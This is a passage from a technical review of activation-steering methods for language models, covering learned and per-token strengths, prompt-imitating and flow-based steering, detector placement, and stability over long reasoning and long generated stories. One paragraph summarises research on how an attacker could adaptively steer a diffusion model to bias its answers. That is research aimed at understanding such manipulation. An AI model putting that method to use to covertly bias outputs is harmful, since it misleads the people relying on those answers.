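Learned strengths can also steer different parts of an answer in different ways. Hsu and colleagues gave a model structured data with two text fields and, using a single vector at each layer, steered one field towards positive sentiment and the other towards negative. A fixed strength could not do this because it pushes both fields in the same direction. Learned strengths would suit the report that should be formal in its introduction and neutral in its analysis, provided that the activations indicate which part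 the model is writing.

On Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with learned strengths reached 72.4%, more than the difference-in-means vector achieved at a fixed strength. The trained coefficients evidently produce much of the steering effect, so when the strengths are learned, good steering results are not evidence that the direction represents the behaviour.

### Imitating what a prompt does

The ten example answers show the model what to write but not where to apply the edit. *Steer Like the LLM* takes that information from prompting, which already changes activations in a way that often works. Its method, Prompt Steering Replacement, begins by rewriting the effect of an instruction as a series of edits:

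1. The model writes an answer with an instruction in its prompt, such as a request to be sycophantic.
2. The model processes the same answer again without the instruction.
3. At each token, the method subtracts the second activation from the first.

The difference between a token's prompted and unprompted activations is the edit that would turn the unprompted one into the prompted one. These differences vary greatly in length from token to token, so an instruction is not equivalent to adding a constant vector. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction had its strongest effects at punctuation between sentences and at points where the answer could become either more or less sycophantic. It barely affected many of the tokens in between.

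Prompt Steering Replacement imitates this pattern with one direction z per layer and a strength that it computes for each token:

h' = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

The function max(0, x), known as ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If w · h + b is 2 at a full stop, 0.1 at "the" and −0.7 in the middle of a word, the three tokens get edits of 2, 0.1 and 0 times αz. Unlike the learned strengths of Hsu and colleagues, these strengths can switch off completely but can't be negative unless the engineer makes α negative.

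There are two ways to train w, b and z. One minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and the prompted ones, at the edited layer and all later layers. The other makes the prompted answer more likely, without requiring the activations to match. In the personality tests, training uses only answers that a judge found coherent and that showed the trait.

*Steer Like the LLM* tested three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To make the comparison fair, it adjusted each method's strength until the text was as coherent as prompted text, then scored how strongly the trait appeared from 0 to 100. Every trained edit in this table learned to match the prompted activations:

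| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained per-token strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained per-token strengths, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

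Setting the strength for each token helped a lot with edits at one layer but made little difference with edits at all layers, where constant vectors were slightly better on the smallest model.

Measurements of the activations suggest why. Applying the same edit to every token at one layer initially left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did. By later layers they were closer than without steering, because the model had partly redistributed the effect among the tokens. The model can therefore correct some of the mismatch itself.

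Format instructions, such as writing in a set number of sections, were harder to imitate with steering. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them when prompted, 66.1% with per-token strengths at one layer, and 13.4% with a constant vector trained in the same way. For several kinds of instruction, training hardly reduced the gap between steered and prompted activations, which suggests that a single direction per layer can't represent them. In this case, training on the text of the answer worked better than training on the activations. Some instructions also contain a number, and a vector for "several sections" doesn't specify that the user wants three.

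On AxBench, the version with per-token strengths at all layers scored 0.871 out of 2 for Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 for the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Constant vectors at all layers scored 0.783 and 1.053, so again, most of the improvement over older steering methods didn't require varying the strength. On the 2B model, the per-token version outscored prompting but gave less relevant answers.

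### Learning the direction as well

Prompt Steering Replacement varies how far each token moves but not where it moves. The flow-based method in *Beyond Steering Vector* lets a small neural network choose both. The network receives the activations and a written description of the concept, such as "references to nighttime", and outputs a velocity for each token. The method moves every activation a short way, recomputes the velocities and moves again:

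next h = h + (T/N) · velocity(h, time, description)

N is the number of steps, normally 3, and T acts as the steering strength. If the velocity were always the same vector, the steps would add up to ordinary steering with strength T. The velocity at one token can also depend on earlier tokens, because the network has its own attention layer.

After training on about 16,000 concepts, the network can steer towards a new concept from its description alone. On unseen concepts, it scored 1.015 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 on the 9B model, compared with 1.091 for prompting. The method also stayed effective for values of T from 0.5 to 4, without a separate search for each concept.

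This network's edits had an average cosine similarity of only 0.294. They were more alike within the prompt or within the answer than between the two, and more alike for nearby tokens than for distant ones. This is fairly direct evidence of the mismatch between where a vector is computed and where it is applied. The network could have used one direction everywhere but didn't, so a vector computed from prompt tokens may be a poor match for generated ones.

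Good steering may not require such different directions. The network has 98 million trainable parameters on the smaller model, and many different sets of edits might produce equally good text. Prompt Steering Replacement used a single direction per layer and still reached 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.185 for the flow-based method on concepts from its training set. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different selections of concepts and different training data. Removing the network's attention layer reduced its score on the 2B model from 1.015 to 0.969, so coordination between tokens helped only a little. Replacing the three steps with one had a larger effect, reducing the score to 0.837.

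A more direct test would be to average the trained network's edits over all tokens and apply that average as a constant vector. If the score hardly fell, the variation between tokens would be mostly incidental.

### Whether every token should reach the same projection

These methods disagree about what activations a well-steered text should have. MERA raises all tokens below its threshold to the same projection, and the target rule of Herbster and colleagues does the same for tokens below its boundary. A method by Stolfo and colleagues also adjusts each edit to reach a common projection, the average for examples with the behaviour. The reasoning is that a token which already has some of the behaviour needs a smaller edit, so no token is steered too far.

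*Steer Like the LLM* argues that prompting doesn't bring every token to the same projection. Suppose that three tokens in a review have cheerfulness projections of 0.2 for a full stop, 0.1 for "the" and 1.8 for "lovely". A rule that aims for 2 everywhere adds 1.8, 1.9 and 0.2. An instruction to be cheerful might add 1.5 at the full stop, where the next sentence could go either way, and almost nothing to the other two. Both approaches change "lovely" very little. The main difference is at "the", which gets the largest edit under the equal-projection rule even though its projection is normally low, including in very cheerful text.

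The experiments give the objection some support but don't settle it. Gemma 2 9B followed 30.8% of the format instructions with the method by Stolfo and colleagues, less than half the share it followed with per-token strengths at one layer. But that method also used a difference-in-means vector instead of a trained one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of strengths.

*Right Token, Right Time* found that steering the tokens with the lowest projections worked much better than steering random ones, so a low projection is evidently a useful signal. However, the experiment kept the size of each edit fixed and didn't force tokens to a common value.

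Prompting also may not be the right standard. An instruction acts through attention at every layer, and an edit at one layer may need a different pattern to have the same effect on the output. The constant vectors at all layers did about as well as prompting on personality traits, even though their strength did not vary.

Zhu and Zhu compared adaptive rules with a plain edit to the first one or five tokens. One of these rules, ACT, steers more strongly where a probe finds less of the behaviour. Neither ACT nor the rule based on KL divergence consistently beat the plain edit. Reading every activation may be unnecessary if a few early edits are enough.

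To settle the disagreement, an engineer could compare three ways of setting the strength of one vector at one layer: constant, equal projection, and proportional to the effect of a prompt. All three should have the same average edit size, and the answers should be long enough for repetition to develop.

### Whether one constant strength can suit every answer

Adaptive strength is only worth the trouble if no constant would do. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Out, Bias In*, analyse this for diffusion language models, which predict each masked token repeatedly before fixing it. Let p(t) be the probability of the desired answer after pass t. For small changes, they assume that

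p(t) = γp(t−1) + bα + d

where γ is the share that carries over from the previous pass, b is how strongly the example responds to steering, and d is the pull of the unsteered model. At a constant strength, the probability settles at (bα + d)/(1 − γ). To reach a goal of s, the strength must be at least

((1 − γ)s − d) / b

Each example has its own minimum strength. Suppose the goal is 0.9, γ is 0.5 and d is 0.05. An example with b = 0.2 needs a strength of 2, while one with b = 0.1 needs 4. If the first example's text becomes incoherent above 3, no single constant works for both, although a different constant would work for each. The proof covers only this simplified model, and it applies only when the minimum for some examples is higher than the maximum that works for others.

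Hashmi and colleagues found that adjusting the steering strength after each pass produced a larger shift than a constant strength in one diffusion model, but not in another. They were studying how an attacker might bias a model's answers, and measured how much more often the model chose a particular option over its alternative. In the first model, adjusting the strength produced a shift of 14.9 percentage points and 7.8% invalid outputs, while a constant with the same average strength produced a shift of 1.7 points and 20.8% invalid outputs. When they held each example at its own average from the adaptive run, the shift was 6.7 points, so in this model it mattered when the strength was applied, and not just how much each example received. In the second model, a well-chosen constant produced a shift of 22.6 points, compared with 20.3 for the adjusted strength.

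The variation between examples surely carries over to ordinary generation. Tan and colleagues studied models that write one token after another, and found that the same vector had a strong effect on some questions and the opposite effect on others. If a strength that is too weak for one prompt already breaks the output for another, no constant strength will suit both, in any kind of model.

The remedy is less suited to ordinary models, which normally predict each token only once. A diffusion model predicts an unfinished token many times, so the controller can measure the effect of its last edit and correct it before the token becomes final. With an ordinary model, an engineer could make trial runs before committing to a token, as Dynamic Activation Composition does, or generate several continuations and use a probe to choose among them, but both take extra computation.

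A controller can use less computation by taking its feedback from tokens the model has already written. *Right Token, Right Time* adapts such a controller, which uses the record of earlier tokens to set the probability of steering the next one. This can bring drifting text back towards the target but can't undo an unwanted word, so it suits behaviours that build up over many sentences better than those decided by a single word, such as an opening yes or no. Hashmi and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers, so their results don't show how well feedback would work for either kind of behaviour in long text.

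### Detectors used outside the data they were fitted on

An adaptive method replaces one fixed strength with a detector or a formula, and the engineer has to fit that somewhere too. The original problem can then return in a new place:

| Method | What the strength rule was fitted on | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Target and mirror rules | Averages over whole responses | Single tokens |
| In-Distribution Steering | The last prompt token | Every token |
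| *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* | Averages over unsteered sentences | Single tokens, after edits at earlier layers |
| Learned strengths (Hsu and colleagues) | Every token of ten example answers | Every token of the model's own text |
| Prompt Steering Replacement | Every token of prompted answers | Every token of the model's own text |

Some methods put even more distance between where the edit is computed and where it is applied. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) computes a gate once, at the last token of the prompt, and reuses its value for the entire answer. Another coefficient changes with each token, but if the gate is wrongly closed at the prompt, it stays closed for the whole answer.

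Fitting the boundary to response averages is risky because averages vary much less than single tokens. Suppose that honest responses have an average projection of 1 and dishonest ones −1, and that a boundary at 0 separates them with hardly any overlap. If the tokens in an honest response are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a quarter of them still fall below 0, and the rule would edit them. In neutral text with an average of 0, it would edit half the tokens.

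Herbster and colleagues checked for this and found that honest and dishonest responses remain separable at the level of single tokens. Their detector also transferred well to new kinds of dishonesty. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, Llama's score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule and to 75.5% with the mirror rule. The same direction worked on a version of the model that fine-tuning had made less honest. But a detector that separates its two training classes can still be unreliable on other text, and the trouble with neutral text appeared only in the general benchmarks.

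Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose averages because nobody can label which tokens make a sentence toxic. They train the gate on unsteered activations, but argue that if earlier layers have already moved a token away from toxicity, the gate applies a weaker edit. A version they trained with the earlier edits in place performed about as well, which suggests that training on unsteered activations does little harm in their tests.

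The argument assumes that a better-looking activation means better text. Jayabahu and Adeleke's experiments showed that a projection can rise while the behaviour gets worse. In that case, a detector that uses the same direction would switch steering off too early, because it treats the higher projection as success. An engineer can guard against this by fitting the detector on one set of examples and judging the resulting text with a method that doesn't use the activations.

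Training through the steered model reduces part of the gap. Prompt Steering Replacement, the flow-based method and the learned-strength method of Hsu and colleagues all apply their edits at every token while processing the training answers, so later tokens already attend to an edited cache. But the answers themselves still come from a prompted model, another model or a dataset. None of these methods trains on the odd sentences that its own edits may produce, where correction matters most.

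An engineer can check the method by running it on neutral text and on good answers that need no steering, then plotting the share of tokens edited and the average edit size for each block of 200 tokens. If the method edits half the tokens in an ordinary recipe, its boundary is in the wrong place. If the edits to good answers grow steadily with position, the detector may be responding to text length rather than the behaviour.

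## Using a vector on longer texts than those it was computed from

A vector computed from short passages may be applied to longer texts. A long prompt can dilute the vector's effect, and a long answer can require applying it many times. A model that extends a text for thousands of steps can also build on its own earlier mistakes.

### Prompts of about a thousand tokens

Bao and colleagues also tested their prompt-only vectors, trained on short instructions, on school maths problems with five worked examples before each one. These prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, so the four edited tokens made up only 0.4%. The model could write up to 512 tokens in reply. Each reply got a steering score from 0 to 2, and the accuracy figures count replies with the right number:

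| Measure and method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering score, full-sequence vector | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Steering score, prompt-only vector | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| Steering score, written instruction | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| Accuracy, no steering | 79% | 93% | 97% |
| Accuracy, full-sequence vector | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| Accuracy, prompt-only vector | 50% | 67% | 79% |
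| Accuracy, written instruction | 61% | 89% | 93% |

On Qwen, the prompt-only vector did better on both measures. On the Gemma models, it preserved far more of the arithmetic but often failed to steer. Its replies stayed relevant on all three models, at 1.91 to 1.93 out of 2, but its rating for including the concept was only 0.36 on Gemma 2 2B, against 1.02 on Qwen. The full-sequence vector kept the concept rating at 1.28 or higher, but relevance fell to between 0.87 and 1.12. Because the full-sequence vector acts on every token, a longer prompt can't dilute it, but it also keeps interfering with the arithmetic.

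Scores varied a lot between concepts, which the averages don't show. On Gemma 2 2B, the prompt-only vectors had an average score of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.52, so some probably worked well while many did almost nothing.

Bao and colleagues attribute the result on Qwen to the model's size and ability. The concept rating rose from 0.36 on the smaller Gemma model to 0.61 on Qwen, but Qwen also comes from a different family, has a different chat template, and was the only large model they tested.

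It's also hard to tell how much the longer prompts weakened steering on Qwen. The prompt-only vector's score barely changed, from 1.10 on short prompts to 1.08 on long ones, but it fell relative to the score for a written instruction, which rose from 1.06 to 1.47. The instruction's score rose perhaps because the replies could be four times as long and the judge tends to give longer replies higher scores.

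A weaker full-sequence vector might have done better. At half strength, its accuracy on Qwen was close to the prompt-only vector's, but Bao and colleagues don't report its steering score on the long prompts.

### What else changes in a long prompt

The worked examples may have weakened steering as much as the length did. They show ordinary solutions without the concept, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that examples in the prompt and steering jointly affect behaviour in Llama 3.1 70B. A thousand tokens of unrelated text might have weakened steering less. The switch from general requests to arithmetic may also have weakened it, as a change of task did for some traits in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*.

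It isn't clear that recomputing the vector from longer prompts helps. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* computed vectors from a question alone and from the same kind of question after a growing number of examples. The first example greatly increased the vector's norm, and further examples increased it slowly in most layers. When scaled to the norm of the vector computed without examples, the vectors computed with examples had a weaker effect than it did, though their effect grew slightly with more examples. A vector from a longer prompt can therefore seem better just because its norm is larger, so a fair comparison has to use vectors with equal norms.

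There is little evidence on much longer inputs. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 180 multiple-choice questions with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Steering changed scores by at most 6.1 percentage points. This could mean that steering is safe on long inputs or, as the paper suggests, that the vectors may not apply as well there. The questions were unrelated to the behaviour that steering was meant to produce, so accuracy on them doesn't show whether steering still produced it.

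Luo and colleagues report that ordinary steering is ineffective when a model has to retrieve information from a long context, and that their key-orthogonal projection works better. Attention rerouting would explain this. As the context grows, the set of tokens that attracts most of the attention stays small, so the model should largely ignore most of the added tokens.

### Repeated edits in a long chain of reasoning

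*VERS* adds a vector many times during an answer to stop a reasoning model from checking its work unnecessarily. It computes the vector using a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained to translate between activations and text. One writes an explanation of an activation, and the other turns an explanation back into an activation. The vector comes from a single piece of reasoning by Qwen3-1.7B:

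1. Find the paragraph breaks where the next paragraph starts with a doubt marker such as "Wait" or "But". There are 35.
2. At each break, have the first model explain the activation. The last paragraph of the explanation predicts what text comes next.
3. Replace that prediction with a fixed one in which the solution simply continues.
4. Have the second model turn both explanations into activations. Subtract the original from the edited version and scale the difference to length 1.
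5. Average the 35 differences and scale the result to length 1.

The researcher chose a solution known to be correct, and chose the paragraph breaks by reading the paragraphs after them. That information isn't available while the model is writing, so the running policy adds the vector at every paragraph break in the reasoning from the 256th token onwards. On the 1.7B model, the added vector has the same norm as the activation it changes.

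Without steering, about 40% of paragraphs after the fifth begin with doubt, so more than half of the edits probably occur at breaks where the model would have continued without doubt anyway. These extra edits may do little harm. In a separate test with single, weaker edits, editing the explanation at a break before "Wait" reduced the share of continuations that began with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector reduced it to 94.1%. At ordinary breaks, both reduced the share from 8.8% to 6.5%.

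Suppressing a useful check does more harm. At one of the 35 breaks, the model had calculated an area of 624 although the problem gave it as 288, so the doubt that followed was justified. The running policy would suppress such a check along with the unnecessary ones.

| Test | Model | Accuracy without steering | Change in percentage points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 90.3% | −0.8 | 45.8% |
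| MATH-500 | 1.7B | 91.2% | −3.1 | 31.3% |
| Competition problems | 1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| Competition problems | 8B | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| Competition problems | 30B | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| Competition problems | 235B | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

For the larger models, *VERS* converts the vector with a fitted linear map and tunes its strength again. The vector shortens answers because of its direction, not just its magnitude, since random vectors of the same magnitude made the 1.7B model's answers no shorter and often longer. But asking for a concise solution cut token use on GSM8K by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy, so the vector gains little over a prompt on easy problems.

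Steering reduced accuracy more on harder problems. On MATH-500, accuracy didn't change at the easiest level and fell by 8.2 points at the hardest. This fits the idea that steering removes checks needed to solve hard problems, but the experiments don't distinguish this from other kinds of damage.

*VERS* tried to predict which checks would be useful, meaning they would turn a wrong answer into a right one, and to skip the edit before them. A probe at paragraph breaks predicted these checks fairly well, but skipping the edit at those breaks preserved no more accuracy than skipping it at random, and it saved fewer tokens. Computing the vector only from unnecessary checks didn't help either, because it was almost identical to a vector computed from useful checks (cosine similarity 0.98 to 0.99).

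**Whether the effect lasts.** The appendix tests for drift by counting paragraphs that begin with doubt at each position in the answer. This test used 120 questions, a closely related vector and edits at every paragraph break:

| Paragraphs | No steering | Steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6 to 10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11 to 15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
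| 16 to 20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21 to 30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31 to 50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect didn't fade, and repetition fell over the course of the steered answers. But 111 of the questions were from GSM8K and no answer could exceed 6,144 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about long work on hard problems. The count also includes only English doubt markers. In one example, when another method blocked those words, the model continued to check its work in Chinese.

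*VERS* also used teacher forcing to measure the effect of the edits left in the KV cache. It ran 789 steered answers through the model twice, once with the edits and once without, and compared the probability of every token. At the tokens right after an edit, the probability typically changed by a factor of several hundred. At the other tokens, where the edits could act only through the cache, 99.1% of the probabilities changed by less than about 20%.

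This is good evidence that the cached edits didn't build up into a large disturbance. But the remaining 0.9% is about 22 tokens per answer, and a different choice at one of them could change the text that follows, an effect that a test on fixed text can't measure.

### A model that reads its own output

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* tests steering over far longer texts. It describes an art installation in which Llama 3.2 3B continues Joseph Conrad's novella about a ship in a storm. At each step, the model reads its own last 10 to 100 passages and writes up to 150 more tokens. The longest runs last 8,464 steps, or up to about 1.27 million tokens.

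An artist rated each of the novella's 529 paragraphs from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane), and these ratings set the target for each step. The steering vector is the average activation at the last token of 74 calm passages minus the average at the last token of 117 stormy ones. The system adds the vector at every generated token to make the story calmer, or subtracts it to make the story stormier. The vector is therefore computed from the last tokens of isolated passages by a human author, but applied to every token of a long text generated by a model.

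The study tried 224 combinations of layer and strength on single continuations and kept eight that ranged from calm to stormy. Continuations with these settings averaged 3.5 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.91 for Conrad's own prose, so steering came with some loss of quality even before the text grew long. The study then compared two ways of using the settings:

- **Static steering** writes one continuation, using the setting that came closest to the current target in the earlier trials.
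- **Adaptive steering** writes a continuation with each of the eight settings. A probe, trained to predict the artist's ratings from a passage's activations, then picks the one closest to the target.

| Method | Rank correlation between probe score and target | Degenerate passages in 529-step runs |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 0.36 | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 58% |

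Without steering, the story's intensity did not follow the target.

The probe score is circular because the same probe selects the passages for adaptive steering and then grades them. Suppose the target is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all eight candidates have a true intensity of 0.5. If the probe's readings range from 0.3 to 0.7, adaptive steering keeps the candidate with the 0.7 reading and gets a perfect score, although the passage's true intensity is off by 0.2. This probably affected the study's results, because selected passages missed the target by an average of only 0.046 in the probe's readings, while the probe's average error on Conrad's paragraphs was 0.17.

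To check the result without the probe, the artist rated 182 shuffled passages in isolation. His ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the target for adaptive steering, compared with 0.29 for written instructions. This is good evidence that adaptive steering changed the intensity of the story. But the study gives no such correlation for static steering, so only the circular measure supports the advantage of adaptive over static steering. The ratings also come from one person, whose judgements were used to train the probe.

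A judge model classified a passage as degenerate if it left the story's world, became repetitive or garbled, or began to sound like an AI assistant. In the 529-step runs, steering made degeneration worse, but 50% of passages were degenerate even without it. In the longest runs, with 100 passages in the context, 79% to 92% of passages were degenerate, both in unsteered and in adaptively steered runs. Over that length, the model's response to its own text evidently affected degeneration more than the vector did.

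### Recovering from degraded text

To measure this feedback, the study had the model continue ten-passage contexts containing different numbers of degenerate passages, without intervention. The judge rated 82% of the next passages clean when all ten context passages were clean, and 28% when all ten were degenerate.

These two figures can go into the toy recursion from earlier. Let x be the degenerate share of the context, and assume that the risk rises in a straight line between the two measurements. The next passage is then degenerate with probability

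0.18 + 0.54x

which levels off at 0.18 / (1 − 0.54), or 39%. If steering added 5 percentage points of risk at every step, the level would rise to 50%, so feedback would roughly double the damage. The real runs did worse than 39% even without steering, so the straight line probably underestimates the feedback, particularly in longer contexts.

The study tried two main remedies. One adds a corrective vector at every token, computed as the average activation for Conrad's paragraphs minus the average for degenerate passages. The other has a probe check each new passage for degeneration and makes the model try again, up to eight times, if the passage fails. In contexts with at least two degenerate passages, the share of clean continuations changed as follows:

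| Remedy | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective steering at every token | 1.8 | −0.9 to 4.4 |
| Resampling when the probe detects degeneration | 14.6 | 12.0 to 17.3 |
| The same, with corrective steering on retries | 13.7 | 10.9 to 16.4 |

The strength tests help explain why the corrective vector failed. Strong steering in the middle layers succeeded from every starting passage by the probe's measure, but the judge rated the text as worse. When the starting text was degenerate, 83% of continuations were clean without steering, 78% at the lowest strength and 10% at the highest. The study therefore used very weak steering, which preserved the text but had little effect.

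Resampling doesn't have this problem, because it only chooses among passages that the model can already write, but it still depends on the model producing a good one. Passages that passed the probe were clean about 80% of the time, yet the overall gain was modest, which suggests that all eight attempts often failed in badly degraded contexts. Resampling helped most when the text had lapsed into assistant behaviour (19.0 points) and least when it was incoherent (5.3 points).

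Checking every passage also helped over long runs. In the 8,464-step runs, adaptive steering with the degeneracy probe produced 19% to 50% degenerate passages, compared with 79% to 92% without it. The same judge measured these rates and labeled the probe's training data, so confirmation from a second judge or human readers would make the result more convincing.

The improvement came with weaker control. In the 529-step runs, the correlation with the target intensity fell from 0.96 to 0.79. Passages that strayed from the story often scored as calm on the intensity probe, so rejecting them left few candidates when the target was calm.

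### Why VERS stayed stable and the story did not

The obvious explanation is that the edits are sparse. The drift test applies them only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3% to 5% of its tokens, while the story's vector acts on every token. *VERS* uses longer vectors, but averaged over all tokens, its edits add only about 0.03 to 0.05 activation lengths per token. The story's settings came from a range of 0.05 to 0.5. *VERS* also cites a 2026 study by Kang and colleagues in which edits at every token made the output incoherent after a few conversation turns.

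*Right Token, Right Time* gives more direct evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, where steering fewer tokens kept the text more fluent but didn't make it as good as unsteered text. When one of its methods steered a fifth of the tokens against toxicity, perplexity rose from 23.0 to 27.2. It rose to 33.5 with half of the tokens steered and to 48.6 with all of them steered. A judge preferred the unsteered answers about 60% of the time, whether the method steered a fifth of the tokens or all of them.

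Constant edits can't be the main cause of the story's collapse, because half of its passages failed without steering. Edits left in the cache probably aren't the main cause either. The set of passages in the context changes at every step, so the model presumably has to process them again, which would discard the earlier edits and keep only the words.

The task is probably more important. A maths answer has an end and its question stays in the context throughout, whereas the story is open-ended and its opening paragraph drops out of the ten-passage window after a few steps. Only the system prompt then remains to guide the text. When that prompt's rules about setting, cast and style were removed, the invented characters' share of character mentions rose from 4% to 73%.

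**The model's training** may also matter, since Qwen3, used in the drift test for *VERS*, has learned to write long chains of reasoning. Size is a less plausible reason, because that model has 1.7B parameters and the one that wrote the story has 3B. *VERS* also computes its vector at paragraph breaks in the model's own reasoning and applies it at paragraph breaks. The story's vector comes from text the model did not write and is applied to many kinds of token that weren't used to compute it. Neither study isolates the effect of this difference.

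The two studies also define success differently. The drift test for *VERS* mainly measures whether paragraphs begin with doubt, while the story's judge checks for almost any kind of failure. On harder, competition-level problems, the steered 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers. When *VERS* raised the strength from 1.5 to 2 on the 235B model, 39% of answers reached the token limit.
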